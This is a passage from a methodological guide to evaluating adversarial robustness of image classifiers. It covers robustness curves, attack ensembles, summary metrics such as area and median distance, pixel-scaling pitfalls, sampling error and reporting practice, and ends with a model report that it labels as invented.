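The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist, and real defences may behave much better. But it applies to sweeps as well as to single budgets. Even in a sweep of eight budgets, two curves can cross twice between neighbouring budgets.

The robustness curves of well-known defences can cross. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) plotted curves for 16 models, eight each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, TRADES was more accurate than PGD adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). The larger budget is well beyond half the distance between CIFAR-10's classes, so it's unclear whether the reversal matters. Dong and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers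 to present results mainly as curves.

A second curve plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed budget. It shows how much work an attacker needs, but it can't replace the curve of accuracy against budget, because a defence that takes longer to break may end up with the same robust accuracy as one that breaks sooner.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that comparisons between attacks have the same problem, since an attack can do well at one budget and poorly at another.

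A curve can also show that a defence fits its training budget too closely. Risse and colleagues plotted models trained with MMR and adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both curves change slope at about 0.1. Training may have moved the decision boundary only just past 0.1. This would raise the score at 0.1, and only tests at other budgets would reveal it.

### Thirty defences and three attack ensembles

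Scionis and colleagues published the largest recent test of curves against fixed budgets in July 2026. They tested 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. To measure the curves, they built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that use at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

They started from a pool of seven attacks, all with versions aimed at particular wrong classes and five with optional restarts. One was a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after each success and expands it after each failure. They scored every combination of attacks by

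(ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the curve that the combination measures, A* is the area under the lowest curve that the full pool can produce, and ε₀ is the budget at which that lowest curve reaches zero. A score of 1 means that the combination did as well as the full pool.

A simple program then built the ensembles by starting with no attacks and repeatedly adding whatever improved the average score most per extra pass. Under ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble uses 3,200 of its 4,000 passes on the new version of Auto-PGD and 800 on another attack, FMN. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue later if the result is unclear.

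The program used 17 of the models, which left 13 for a fair comparison with AutoAttack. The table shows the number of those 13 on which the 12,000-pass ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack. The usual budgets are the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet conventions, with a budget of 40 for ImageNet under ℓ1.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the usual budget | Average difference at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
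| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | ensemble stronger by 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | ensemble stronger by 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | AutoAttack stronger by 0.2 points |

The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack across the whole curve may be slightly exaggerated. AutoAttack produces no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the scores with straight lines. Where a curve flattens out towards zero, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This could explain part of the difference under ℓ∞, where the average scores are 99.6% for the ensemble and 99.2% for AutoAttack.

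AutoAttack is still the slightly better choice under ℓ∞ at a single budget, but under ℓ2 it can be noticeably too weak on ImageNet photographs. At an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, one ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 15.5% under the ensemble. Evaluators who report ℓ2 results on Imagenette should therefore add minimum-norm attacks.

Nearly all of the 30 models changed rank as the budget varied, but some of these changes probably mean little. At 4/255, the top three ImageNet models scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, so different results on a few images out of 1,000 could reorder them.

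Some evidence also supports the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models, both on ImageNet, whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget. If that count is complete, nearly all ℓ∞ crossings occur at smaller budgets, and the order of models at 4/255 or 8/255 is a good guide to their order at larger budgets.

Curves can also save computation when one model is clearly worse. In one example, a CIFAR-10 defence attacked with 4,000 passes scored lower at every budget than a rival attacked with 12,000. More passes could only lower the first curve, so the defence was rejected after a third of the work. The comparison is conclusive only for that attack ensemble, because a stronger attack might lower the rival's curve too.

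### Mean, median and area

If one model's curve is higher than another's at every budget, that model also has the larger mean distance, median distance and area under the curve up to any budget limit. The choice of summary affects the ranking only when the curves cross, and then the ranking depends on how each summary weights the budgets.

**Area and mean distance.** An image contributes to the curve from a budget of zero up to its own distance d(x), so the area under the whole curve is the mean distance. If the evaluator stops at an upper limit ε_max, then

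A(ε_max) = ∫ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) · Σ min(d(x), ε_max),

with the integral running from 0 to ε_max. For the five images with distances 0, 3, 6, 6 and 20, the mean is 7. A limit of 8 counts the last image as 8 and lowers the result to 4.6.

Bouniot and colleagues divide the area by ε_max, which here gives 4.6/8 = 57.5%. This is the model's average accuracy if every budget from 0 to ε_max is equally likely. For Addepalli and colleagues' Imagenette models, joining the AutoAttack scores at 0, 8/255 and 16/255 with straight lines gives 58.3% for their defence and 56.6% for the AWP baseline. The defence also scores higher at each of the three budgets, so the ranking was already clear without the area.

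Without an upper limit, the mean gives too much weight to images that are hard to attack. In the example with five images, the last one contributes 20 of the total of 35. In an extreme case, a classifier that answers "church" to every Imagenette image is right on about a tenth of them at every budget. No ℓ∞ perturbation can exceed 255/255, so the area under its robustness curve is about 25.5/255. If the AWP baseline's accuracy fell in a straight line from 28.86% at 16/255 to zero at 32/255, its area would be about 11.4/255, and the constant classifier would be rated more than twice as robust.

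One remedy is to count only the area above chance, which is 10% for ten classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes such a measure, the Accuracy-Robustness Area, but criticises it for still using the whole curve and ignoring how people plan to use the model. With the ballot scanners, an attack on 10% of blank bubbles could change an election, so an average that includes large budgets would hide the results at small budgets, which matter most.

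Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show how an average can mislead researchers. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If a large enough share of the copies get the same answer, the method can prove that no ℓ2 perturbation up to a certain radius changes the result. Researchers often rank such defences by the average radius, counting wrong answers as a radius of zero.

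Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily high average with enough noisy copies. They compare it with a classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, in a setting with two equally common classes.

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
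| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. The average also gives heavy weight to progress on easy images. With the standard settings, raising the share of correct copies from 99% to 99.9% increases an image's radius as much as raising it from 0% to about 76%. Sun and colleagues exploited this by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones, and got the highest average radius then reported on CIFAR-10.

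Distances found by attacks don't come from the same formula, so the bias towards easy images may be weaker for them. But the mean still counts an increase from 20/255 to 25/255 as much as one from 0 to 5/255, even though the second corrects an error on the unperturbed image. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution instead of the average, and the robustness curve is that distribution for attacks.

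A few very robust images have little effect on the median distance. Carlini and colleagues call the mean or median distance the most useful single number for attacks without a fixed budget. If misclassified images count as having zero distance, the median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, so computing it doesn't require choosing an upper limit.

However, the median is only one point on the curve. The next table gives results from Dong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 under BIM, which is PGD without a random start.

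| Defence | Median ℓ∞ distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.037 | 56.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| Random noise in the network | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Training with provable guarantees | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 0.008 | 12.2% |
| JPEG compression | 0.008 | 3.2% |

The noisy network has a slightly larger median than the network with provable guarantees, but its accuracy at 8/255 is almost 11 points lower. The last two defences have the same median, but one is nearly four times as accurate as the other at 8/255.

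The median also depends on how the evaluator treats misclassified images. Linear interpolation between the AWP baseline's AutoAttack scores on Imagenette gives a median of about 10.1/255 if misclassified images count as zero and 12.5/255 if the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out favours models with low clean accuracy, because it removes more of their difficult images from the calculation.

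The median can also hide a failed attack. Cinà and colleagues point out that it does not show whether the attack succeeds at larger budgets. When the Carlini–Wagner attack stalled on the JPEG-defended Imagenette classifier, accuracy was 51.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 4 and stayed at 28.1% from 7 upwards. The median was a little above 4, which does not look unusual. An evaluator computing the mean would have noticed the problem, because more than a quarter of the images had no distance to average.

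### The upper limit brings the choice back

The area under a robustness curve combines many budgets, but someone has to choose the largest budget to include. The results from Risse and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The table has no clean accuracies, so we start the area at 1/255 and join the points with straight lines to compare adversarial training with KW.

At 2/255, the lines give 52% for adversarial training and 52.3% for KW. From 1/255 to 2/255, the areas in units of 1/255 are therefore:

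- adversarial training: (0.62 + 0.52)/2 × 1 = 0.57
- KW: (0.57 + 0.523)/2 × 1 = 0.55

From 1/255 to 8/255 they are:

- adversarial training: (0.62 + 0.32)/2 × 3 + (0.32 + 0.08)/2 × 4 = 2.21
- KW: (0.57 + 0.43)/2 × 3 + (0.43 + 0.27)/2 × 4 = 2.90

Adversarial training has the larger area if the limit is 2/255, and KW has the larger area if it is 8/255. The order changes at about 2.9/255. Someone who wanted to favour adversarial training could no longer do so by testing only at 1/255, but could still choose a low limit.

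Three budgets are also too few to calculate the area under the curve precisely. Accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so the area from 1/255 to 8/255 could be anywhere from 1.28 to 3.14 for adversarial training and from 2.37 to 3.43 for KW. These ranges overlap, so the three points don't determine which defence has the larger area. Minimum-norm attacks avoid this problem because they give the whole measured curve.

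Bouniot and colleagues used two upper limits, 16/255 and 30/255, and how their models ranked sometimes depended on the limit. They compared "Madry" adversarial training, which uses only adversarial examples, with a "Mixed" version that also trains on clean images. They also tested their own defence, which pulls the network's outputs for clean and attacked images together and in which a setting σ controls how the gap is measured. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a training budget of 8/255, but the two pairs use different networks and attacks.

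| Model | Average accuracy up to 16/255 | Average accuracy up to 30/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Madry | 52.05% | 36.07% |
| Mixed | 52.22% | 34.89% |
| Their defence, σ = 1 | 44.26% | 29.69% |
| Their defence, σ = 10 | 44.69% | 28.09% |

Mixed training has a slightly higher average over budgets up to 16/255, but Madry training has the higher average when the range extends to 30/255. The ranking reverses because of the budgets between the two limits, where Madry averages about 17.8% and Mixed about 15.1%. The researchers say the class becomes hard to recognise towards the end of that range, so Madry's advantage comes partly from budgets at which the original labels may be wrong.

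The choice of limit also affected their defence's settings. Bouniot and colleagues adopted σ = 1 as the most robust overall, although σ = 10 does better on CIFAR-10 with the limit at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, σ = 1 wins at both limits. Comparing it with σ = 100 on that dataset shows why they preferred an area to a single budget. σ = 100 scores higher at 2/255 (47.09% against 42.46%) but lower at 8/255 (24.02% against 28.77%).

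For Imagenette, the natural limit is the largest budget at which a labelling study finds that the labels still hold, with the distance between classes as a rough upper bound. The evaluator should fix this limit before seeing the results, as with the headline budget. The area under the curve up to 16/255 gives the range from 8/255 to 16/255 as much weight as the range below it, so even a well-justified limit reflects a judgement about which budgets matter.

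### Scores relative to a pool of defences

Scionis and colleagues propose an index that needs no chosen limit. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary defence that always does as well as the best real one, and its curve is the "defence frontier". The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model f is

DOI(f) = (area under f's curve) / (area under the frontier).

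Both areas run up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. By then every model has failed on every image, so each area is simply a mean distance:

DOI(f) = mean of d_f(x) / mean of max_g d_g(x),

where g runs over all the models in the pool. The frontier divides every model's mean distance by the same number, so the DOI ranks models exactly as their mean distances would. It also keeps the mean's main weakness. The upper limit is the budget at which the last image finally fails, whether or not anyone could still recognise the picture.

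The index can rank models differently from accuracy at the usual budget. These are the top five CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, each named after the first researcher on its defence.

| Model | Accuracy at 8/255 | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| Cui | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| Wang | 67.8% | 83.7% |
| Gowal | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| Xu | 64.7% | 79.5% |
| Pang | 62.6% | 81.7% |

Gowal's model is third at 8/255 but first by DOI, so it must be ahead of the other two at some budgets. Pang's model likewise ranks below Xu's at 8/255 but above it by DOI. On ImageNet, the model with the highest accuracy at 4/255 (54.1%) has a DOI of only 75.0%, while one with 51.3% accuracy has a DOI of 79.5%. Each of these reversals requires two curves to cross. The crossings could all be below the usual budgets, but they are more likely to be at larger ones, where a few very robust images can add a lot of area. The reported count of one ℓ∞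 crossing beyond the usual budget therefore looks too low.

The index also requires a choice of norm, and that choice changes the ranking. Gowal's model ranks first of the 20 under ℓ∞ but 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks first under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ∞.

Another problem with the DOI is that one new model can change every model's score when a dataset has few defences. Suppose an evaluator has three Imagenette models, one undefended with a mean distance of 0.5/255 and two defended with means of 10/255 and 11/255, and the frontier's mean is 12/255. The defended models score 83% and 92%, which sounds close to the best possible. If a stronger defence later raises the frontier's mean to 20/255, they score 50% and 55%, although the models and their order haven't changed.

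Adding a model to a pool of 20 will usually change the frontier less than adding one to a smaller pool, but a single model can still have a large effect. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the top model has a DOI of 81.9% and the next has 64.1%. Removing the top model would lower the frontier and raise every other model's score.

A faulty evaluation does even more damage when the pool of defences is small. If one defence masks its gradients, the attacks find only large perturbations or none at all, which raises the frontier on every affected image and makes correctly evaluated defences look worse. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, which all use gradients, don't evaluate such defences faithfully. To reduce the problems caused by small pools, they publish a fixed set of models for later researchers to compare against, but it covers only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

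An Imagenette evaluator who wants a single-number summary should use the area under the robustness curve up to a stated limit, reported in units of 1/255 or as an average accuracy. This value depends only on the model, the attack, the test images and the limit, so it doesn't change when other people add their defences to the comparison.

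## Writing up the result

Other laboratories can use a robustness curve only if they can run the same test. RobustBench fixes most of the test conditions for CIFAR-10, so a paper on that dataset can cite the leaderboard instead of listing them. Imagenette has no such benchmark, so a paper that uses it has to list those conditions.

| What to state | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
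| Threat model | the attacker knows the whole defence, and any wrong label counts as an error | nobody can tell which attack would refute the claim |
| Test images | all 3,925 validation images of the current split | readers may compare the score with one from the old set of 500 |
| Image size | 160-pixel version, cropped to 160×160 | an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget could mean several different things |
| Budget | ℓ∞, 8/255, on pixels scaled to [0,1] | the real budget may be several times smaller |
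| Attacks | library version, loss, steps, step size, restarts | a weak attack looks the same as a strong defence |
| Comparison models | architecture, training budget, starting weights, tuning runs | a poor baseline can pass for a good one |
| Software | versions of the main libraries | small differences may come from the installation |
| Counts | images tested, correct without an attack, correct under attack | readers may compare rates with different denominators |

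Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, claims about a defence often cannot be falsified. If the claim is robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds at 1.4 refutes it. An attack that stays within a small ℓ∞ budget but exceeds 1.5 in ℓ2 may reveal a useful limitation, but it does not refute the claim.

The paper should spell out what the attacker knows, because labels such as "white-box" can mislead. The DEEPSEC benchmark, for instance, described its tests as white-box, but according to Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, it generated adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested the defended ones on them, so the attacks never used the defended models' gradients.

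Reporting the full attack settings lets readers judge how strong the attack was. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, reports ten steps of PGD with a step size of ε/10 and no random start. With these settings, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, so a reader may suspect that a stronger attack would lower the scores.

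### Pixel scale, normalisation and image size

Most ImageNet classifiers don't take pixel values between 0 and 1 directly. They first subtract a mean μ from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation σ of about 0.225:

z = (x − μ)/σ.

A change of ε in the pixel value x becomes a change of ε/σ in z. An attack on z needs a budget of (8/255)/0.225, or about 35.6/255, to match 8/255 in pixels. A common error is to apply 8/255 to z, which limits the change in pixel value to 8/255 × 0.225, or about 1.8/255.

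The hypothetical defence at the start of this reference kept 24% accuracy at 8/255 and 81% at 2/255. Someone who made this error would report an accuracy of at least 81% and mislabel it as the result at 8/255.

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* defines its budgets on [0,1] pixels and converts them for models that take normalised input. Making normalisation the model's first layer is simpler, because the attack then works only on unnormalised pixels. It also avoids the need to convert ℓ2 budgets, which have no exact equivalent after normalisation when σ differs between the colour channels.

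The word "normalised" is ambiguous too. Redgrave and Czajka use it to mean scaling pixels to [0,1], which doesn't change a budget stated on that scale. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) scales its images to [−1,1]. That range is twice as wide, so a budget of 8/255 on it would be 4/255 on the [0,1] scale. A paper should give the normalisation formula or the resulting pixel range.

The evaluator can catch most mistakes in scaling the attack budget by converting the attacked images back to [0,1] pixels and finding the largest pixel difference from the originals. For a budget of 8/255, this difference should be about 0.031. A value near 0.007 means that the attack applied the budget to normalised images without rescaling it.

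The evaluator should measure the size of the perturbation after clipping the pixels to the valid range. If an attack adds 0.03 to a pixel value of 0.99, clipping leaves a change of only 0.01. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that random-noise attacks often fail to use their whole budget for this reason, and gives a method for scaling the noise so that it has the right size after clipping. Imagenette photographs with white skies would be especially affected.

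Researchers also have to state whether they applied the attack before or after resizing. An average full-size Imagenette photograph has about 545,000 pixel values, while a 160×160 image has 76,800, so the same ℓ2 budget allows an average change per value 2.7 times as large on the smaller image.

Under ℓ∞, it usually matters less whether the perturbation is added before or after resizing. Averaging neighbouring pixels can't enlarge the largest change, so an attacker who works directly on the network's input is at least as strong as one who edits the file. Some sharper resizing methods, such as bicubic, can enlarge a change, so the paper should name the resizing method.

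### Where the budget starts

With most defences, the budget limits the distance from the original photograph, even if the defence then compresses or denoises the image.

In a preemptive defence, the owner of a photograph alters it slightly before publishing it, to make later attacks less likely to succeed. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) allows the owner to change each CIFAR-10 pixel value by up to 8/255. The attacker may then change each value by up to another 8/255, so pixel values in the final image can differ from the original by up to 16/255.

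In the main test, this defence raises a robust classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.0% to 86.3%. The 86.3% assumes that the attacker must stay within 8/255 of the published version. If that budget were measured from the original photograph instead, the attacker could produce exactly the same images as if the owner had done nothing, so in the worst case the defence would add no robustness.

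That may be a realistic limit, since an attacker often has only the published version. However, a labelling study of original photographs attacked at 8/255 doesn't show that people still recognise images 16/255 away from the originals. A paper on such a defence should state both distances and report a label check at the larger one.

Wang and colleagues also use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence. They separately test an attacker with full access to the defence, who applies it again, measures the change and subtracts that change from the published image. This lowers accuracy to 76.2%, close to the score without the defence. A paper that reports such an attack should also say whether the subtraction counts towards the attacker's budget.

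### Software and code

The same trained network can give different answers on different installations. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that both the clean and robust accuracy of ImageNet models changed with the version of PyTorch, the library that ran them.

They ran both attacks themselves instead of copying AutoAttack's scores from RobustBench, because they were measuring very small differences. On five ImageNet models, their attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. With 5,000 test images, that is one to three images per model. If they had copied the scores, a change of library could have created or hidden a gap of this size.

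Releasing code settles many questions that a paper leaves open. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the exact model behind the reported scores, with a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an image. They cite a study of defences from a 2018 conference in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

### Combining several attacks

A defence counts as robust on an image only if the image survives every attack. For N test images, a classifier f and a set of attacks a, robust accuracy is

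(1/N) · Σ minₐ 1[f(a(x)) = y],

where a(x) is the image that attack a produces from x, and y is the true label. The term for an image is 1 if the classifier is right after every attack, and 0 if any attack succeeds.

Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack breaks images 1 to 4 and another breaks images 4 to 7. Each attack leaves 60% accuracy, so the average is also 60%. But together they break seven images, so robust accuracy is 30%.

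Averaging also makes a defence look more robust when weak attacks are included. If one strong attack leaves 30% accuracy and four weak ones leave 90% each, the average is 78%. Carlini criticises DEEPSEC for averaging over norms as well as attacks. DEEPSEC's averages describe an attacker who picks a norm at random, then an attack at random, and uses it even if a better one is available.

Repeated runs of a random attack should also be combined image by image, with an image counted as broken if any run breaks it. Melamed and colleagues ran their CIFAR-100 attacks five times and used the best run. Combining the five runs would have made the attack at least as strong without any more runs.

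### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Papers often report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. Like the η in Gerlach and colleagues' rule for choosing a budget, it usually leaves out images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. For Addepalli and colleagues' Imagenette defence, with 82.98% clean accuracy and 59.31% robust accuracy at 8/255, the success rate is

1 − 59.31/82.98 = 28.5%.

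A reader who subtracts this from 100% gets 71.5%, which is 12 points too high for robust accuracy.

The two measures can also rank defences differently. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% has an attack success rate of 20%, better than the 28.5% above, although it labels far fewer images correctly under attack.

Carlini found a worse mix-up in DEEPSEC, which reported a 39% success rate for one attack and 16.3% for a stronger version of it. DEEPSEC calculated the first rate from only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, and the second from all 1,000. The stronger attack had broken 163 images, compared with about 52 for the weaker one.

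Some papers count any change in the classifier's answer as a successful attack, even if the original answer was wrong. Publishing the three counts in the table at the start of this section lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the photographs that a classifier might see, so its score would differ somewhat on another sample. If p is the measured accuracy on N images, the usual 95% margin is

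1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N).

The margin is largest at 50% accuracy:

| Test images | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 3,925 | 1.6 points |

This margin doesn't allow for weak attacks, which can inflate a score by far more.

Addepalli and colleagues report 57.40% accuracy for their baseline and 59.31% for their defence on Imagenette under AutoAttack at 8/255. On 3,925 images, these scores correspond to 2,253 and 2,328 correct answers, so the defence gets 75 more images right, a gain of 1.91 points. The 59.31% score can't come from the old validation set, because scores on its 500 images go up in steps of 0.2 points.

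If the two models had been tested on separate samples of 3,925 images, the margin on the difference would be

1.96 · √((0.574 × 0.426 + 0.593 × 0.407)/3,925) = 2.2 points.

The gain is smaller than the margin of error, so it could be due to chance. But this calculation doesn't account for both models being tested on the same images.

### Comparing models on the same images

Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number of images that only the new defence gets right under attack, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, and its 95% margin is approximately

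1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

For the published gain, b − c is 75, but the two percentages don't reveal b and c separately. The margin depends on how often the models disagree:

| Only the defence is right | Only the baseline is right | Margin on the 1.91-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 125 | 0.9 points |
| 500 | 425 | 1.5 points |
| 992 | 917 | 2.2 points |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if the models' errors were unrelated. Robust classifiers tend to fail on many of the same difficult images, so the true margin is probably smaller. The gain would be distinguishable from chance if the models disagreed on fewer than about 1,460 images, or 37% of the test set. That seems likely, but confirming it requires the results for each image.

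### Repeated training runs

A paired comparison applies only to the two trained networks being compared. Retraining with the same methods but different random starting weights could give a different result. Testing on more images can't show how much the result varies between training runs, and more training runs can't make up for a small test set, so a paper needs to report both kinds of uncertainty.

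Addepalli and colleagues trained their defence three times on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 8/255 had a standard deviation of only 0.115 points between runs. If both methods varied that little on Imagenette, three runs of each would give a margin of about 0.3 points on the difference between their averages. But clean accuracy on Imagenette often varies by about a point between runs. If robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin would be 2.3 points, and a gain of 1.9 points would be inconclusive.

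Redgrave and Czajka repeated all their experiments five times. A paper with only three runs should list each score, since a standard deviation computed from three values is very uncertain.

Attack results can also vary between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's single-step attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. A report should average results over training runs, because a user will get one of those networks, but use the worst case on each image across attack runs, because an attacker can try again.

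### Publishing the distance for each image

The most useful supplement to the paper is a small file with one row for each pair of test image and model. Each row should give the image's name, its true label, the model's prediction without an attack, the smallest successful perturbation that any attack produced, its norm, and the attack that produced it.

With this file, others can reuse the results without rerunning the old attacks. A reader who prefers a budget of 6/255 can compute the score at that budget. A later researcher can make a paired comparison with a new defence, leave out images with doubtful labels, or add the results of a new attack.

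Images that the model misclassifies before any attack should have a distance of zero. If no attack succeeded on an image, its row should record that and give the largest budget tried. If the evaluator used only fixed budgets, the file can give a range, such as "above 4/255, at most 8/255".

Publishing the perturbed images also helps, because others can then check them against the model. At 160×160 pixels and full numerical precision, storing one perturbed image per test image takes about 1.2 gigabytes per model before compression. The images need a lossless format, because saving them as JPEGs would alter the perturbations.

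### A model report

The following example and all its numbers are invented. DenoiseAT is a defence that trains a small denoiser and a ResNet-18 classifier together on adversarial examples. The table shows results from each model's first training run.

| Model (invented) | Clean | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.1% | 71.5% | 38.2% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
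| Adversarial training | 82.6% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 79.9% | 77.0% | 70.8% | 57.1% | 28.4% | 1.9% |
| DenoiseAT without denoiser | 82.1% | 81.5% | 80.8% | 79.4% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 56.2% | 27.6% | 1.7% |
| DenoiseAT | 83.4% | 82.8% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 78.2% | 72.5% | 59.6% | 29.0% | 2.0% |

The text beside it could read:

> We trained every model from random weights on Imagenette and gave each method eight tuning runs. We trained the three defended models with a budget of 8/255, which worked best for the baseline. We tested on all 3,925 validation images of the current split, cropped to 160×160 pixels. Budgets are ℓ∞ distances from the cropped photograph, on pixels scaled to [0,1], before normalisation. The attacker knows the classifier and the denoiser. Our headline budget is 8/255. We fixed it before attacking DenoiseAT, as the largest budget in the sweep at which people still recognised the images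 in our labelling study and the adversarially trained baseline kept 40% to 80% of its clean accuracy. We count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. We ran AutoAttack on all models. On DenoiseAT we also ran an adaptive attack, with 1,000 steps of PGD and ten restarts, once using the denoiser's gradients and once using gradients computed as if the denoiser left the image unchanged. AutoAttack alone left 61.3% accuracy at 8/255, and the adaptive attack lowered this to 59.6%. At 8/255, DenoiseAT beats adversarial training by 2.5 points, with a paired 95% margin of 0.9 points. 231 images are robust only with DenoiseAT and 133 only with the baseline. Over three training runs, DenoiseAT scored 59.6%, 59.1% and 59.9%, and the baseline 57.1%, 56.7% and 57.4%. We draw no conclusion from the 0.6-point lead at 16/255. All scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy,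 and we do not claim that DenoiseAT resists other kinds of attack, works as well on other datasets or makes a deployed system secure. We publish the code, library versions, trained models and smallest known perturbation for each image.

The sentence saying that the scores are upper bounds belongs next to them, where readers will see it. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a defence that keeps 68.25% accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Beside that result, the paper states that the figures are an upper bound and refers readers to its adaptive attacks for a stricter test.
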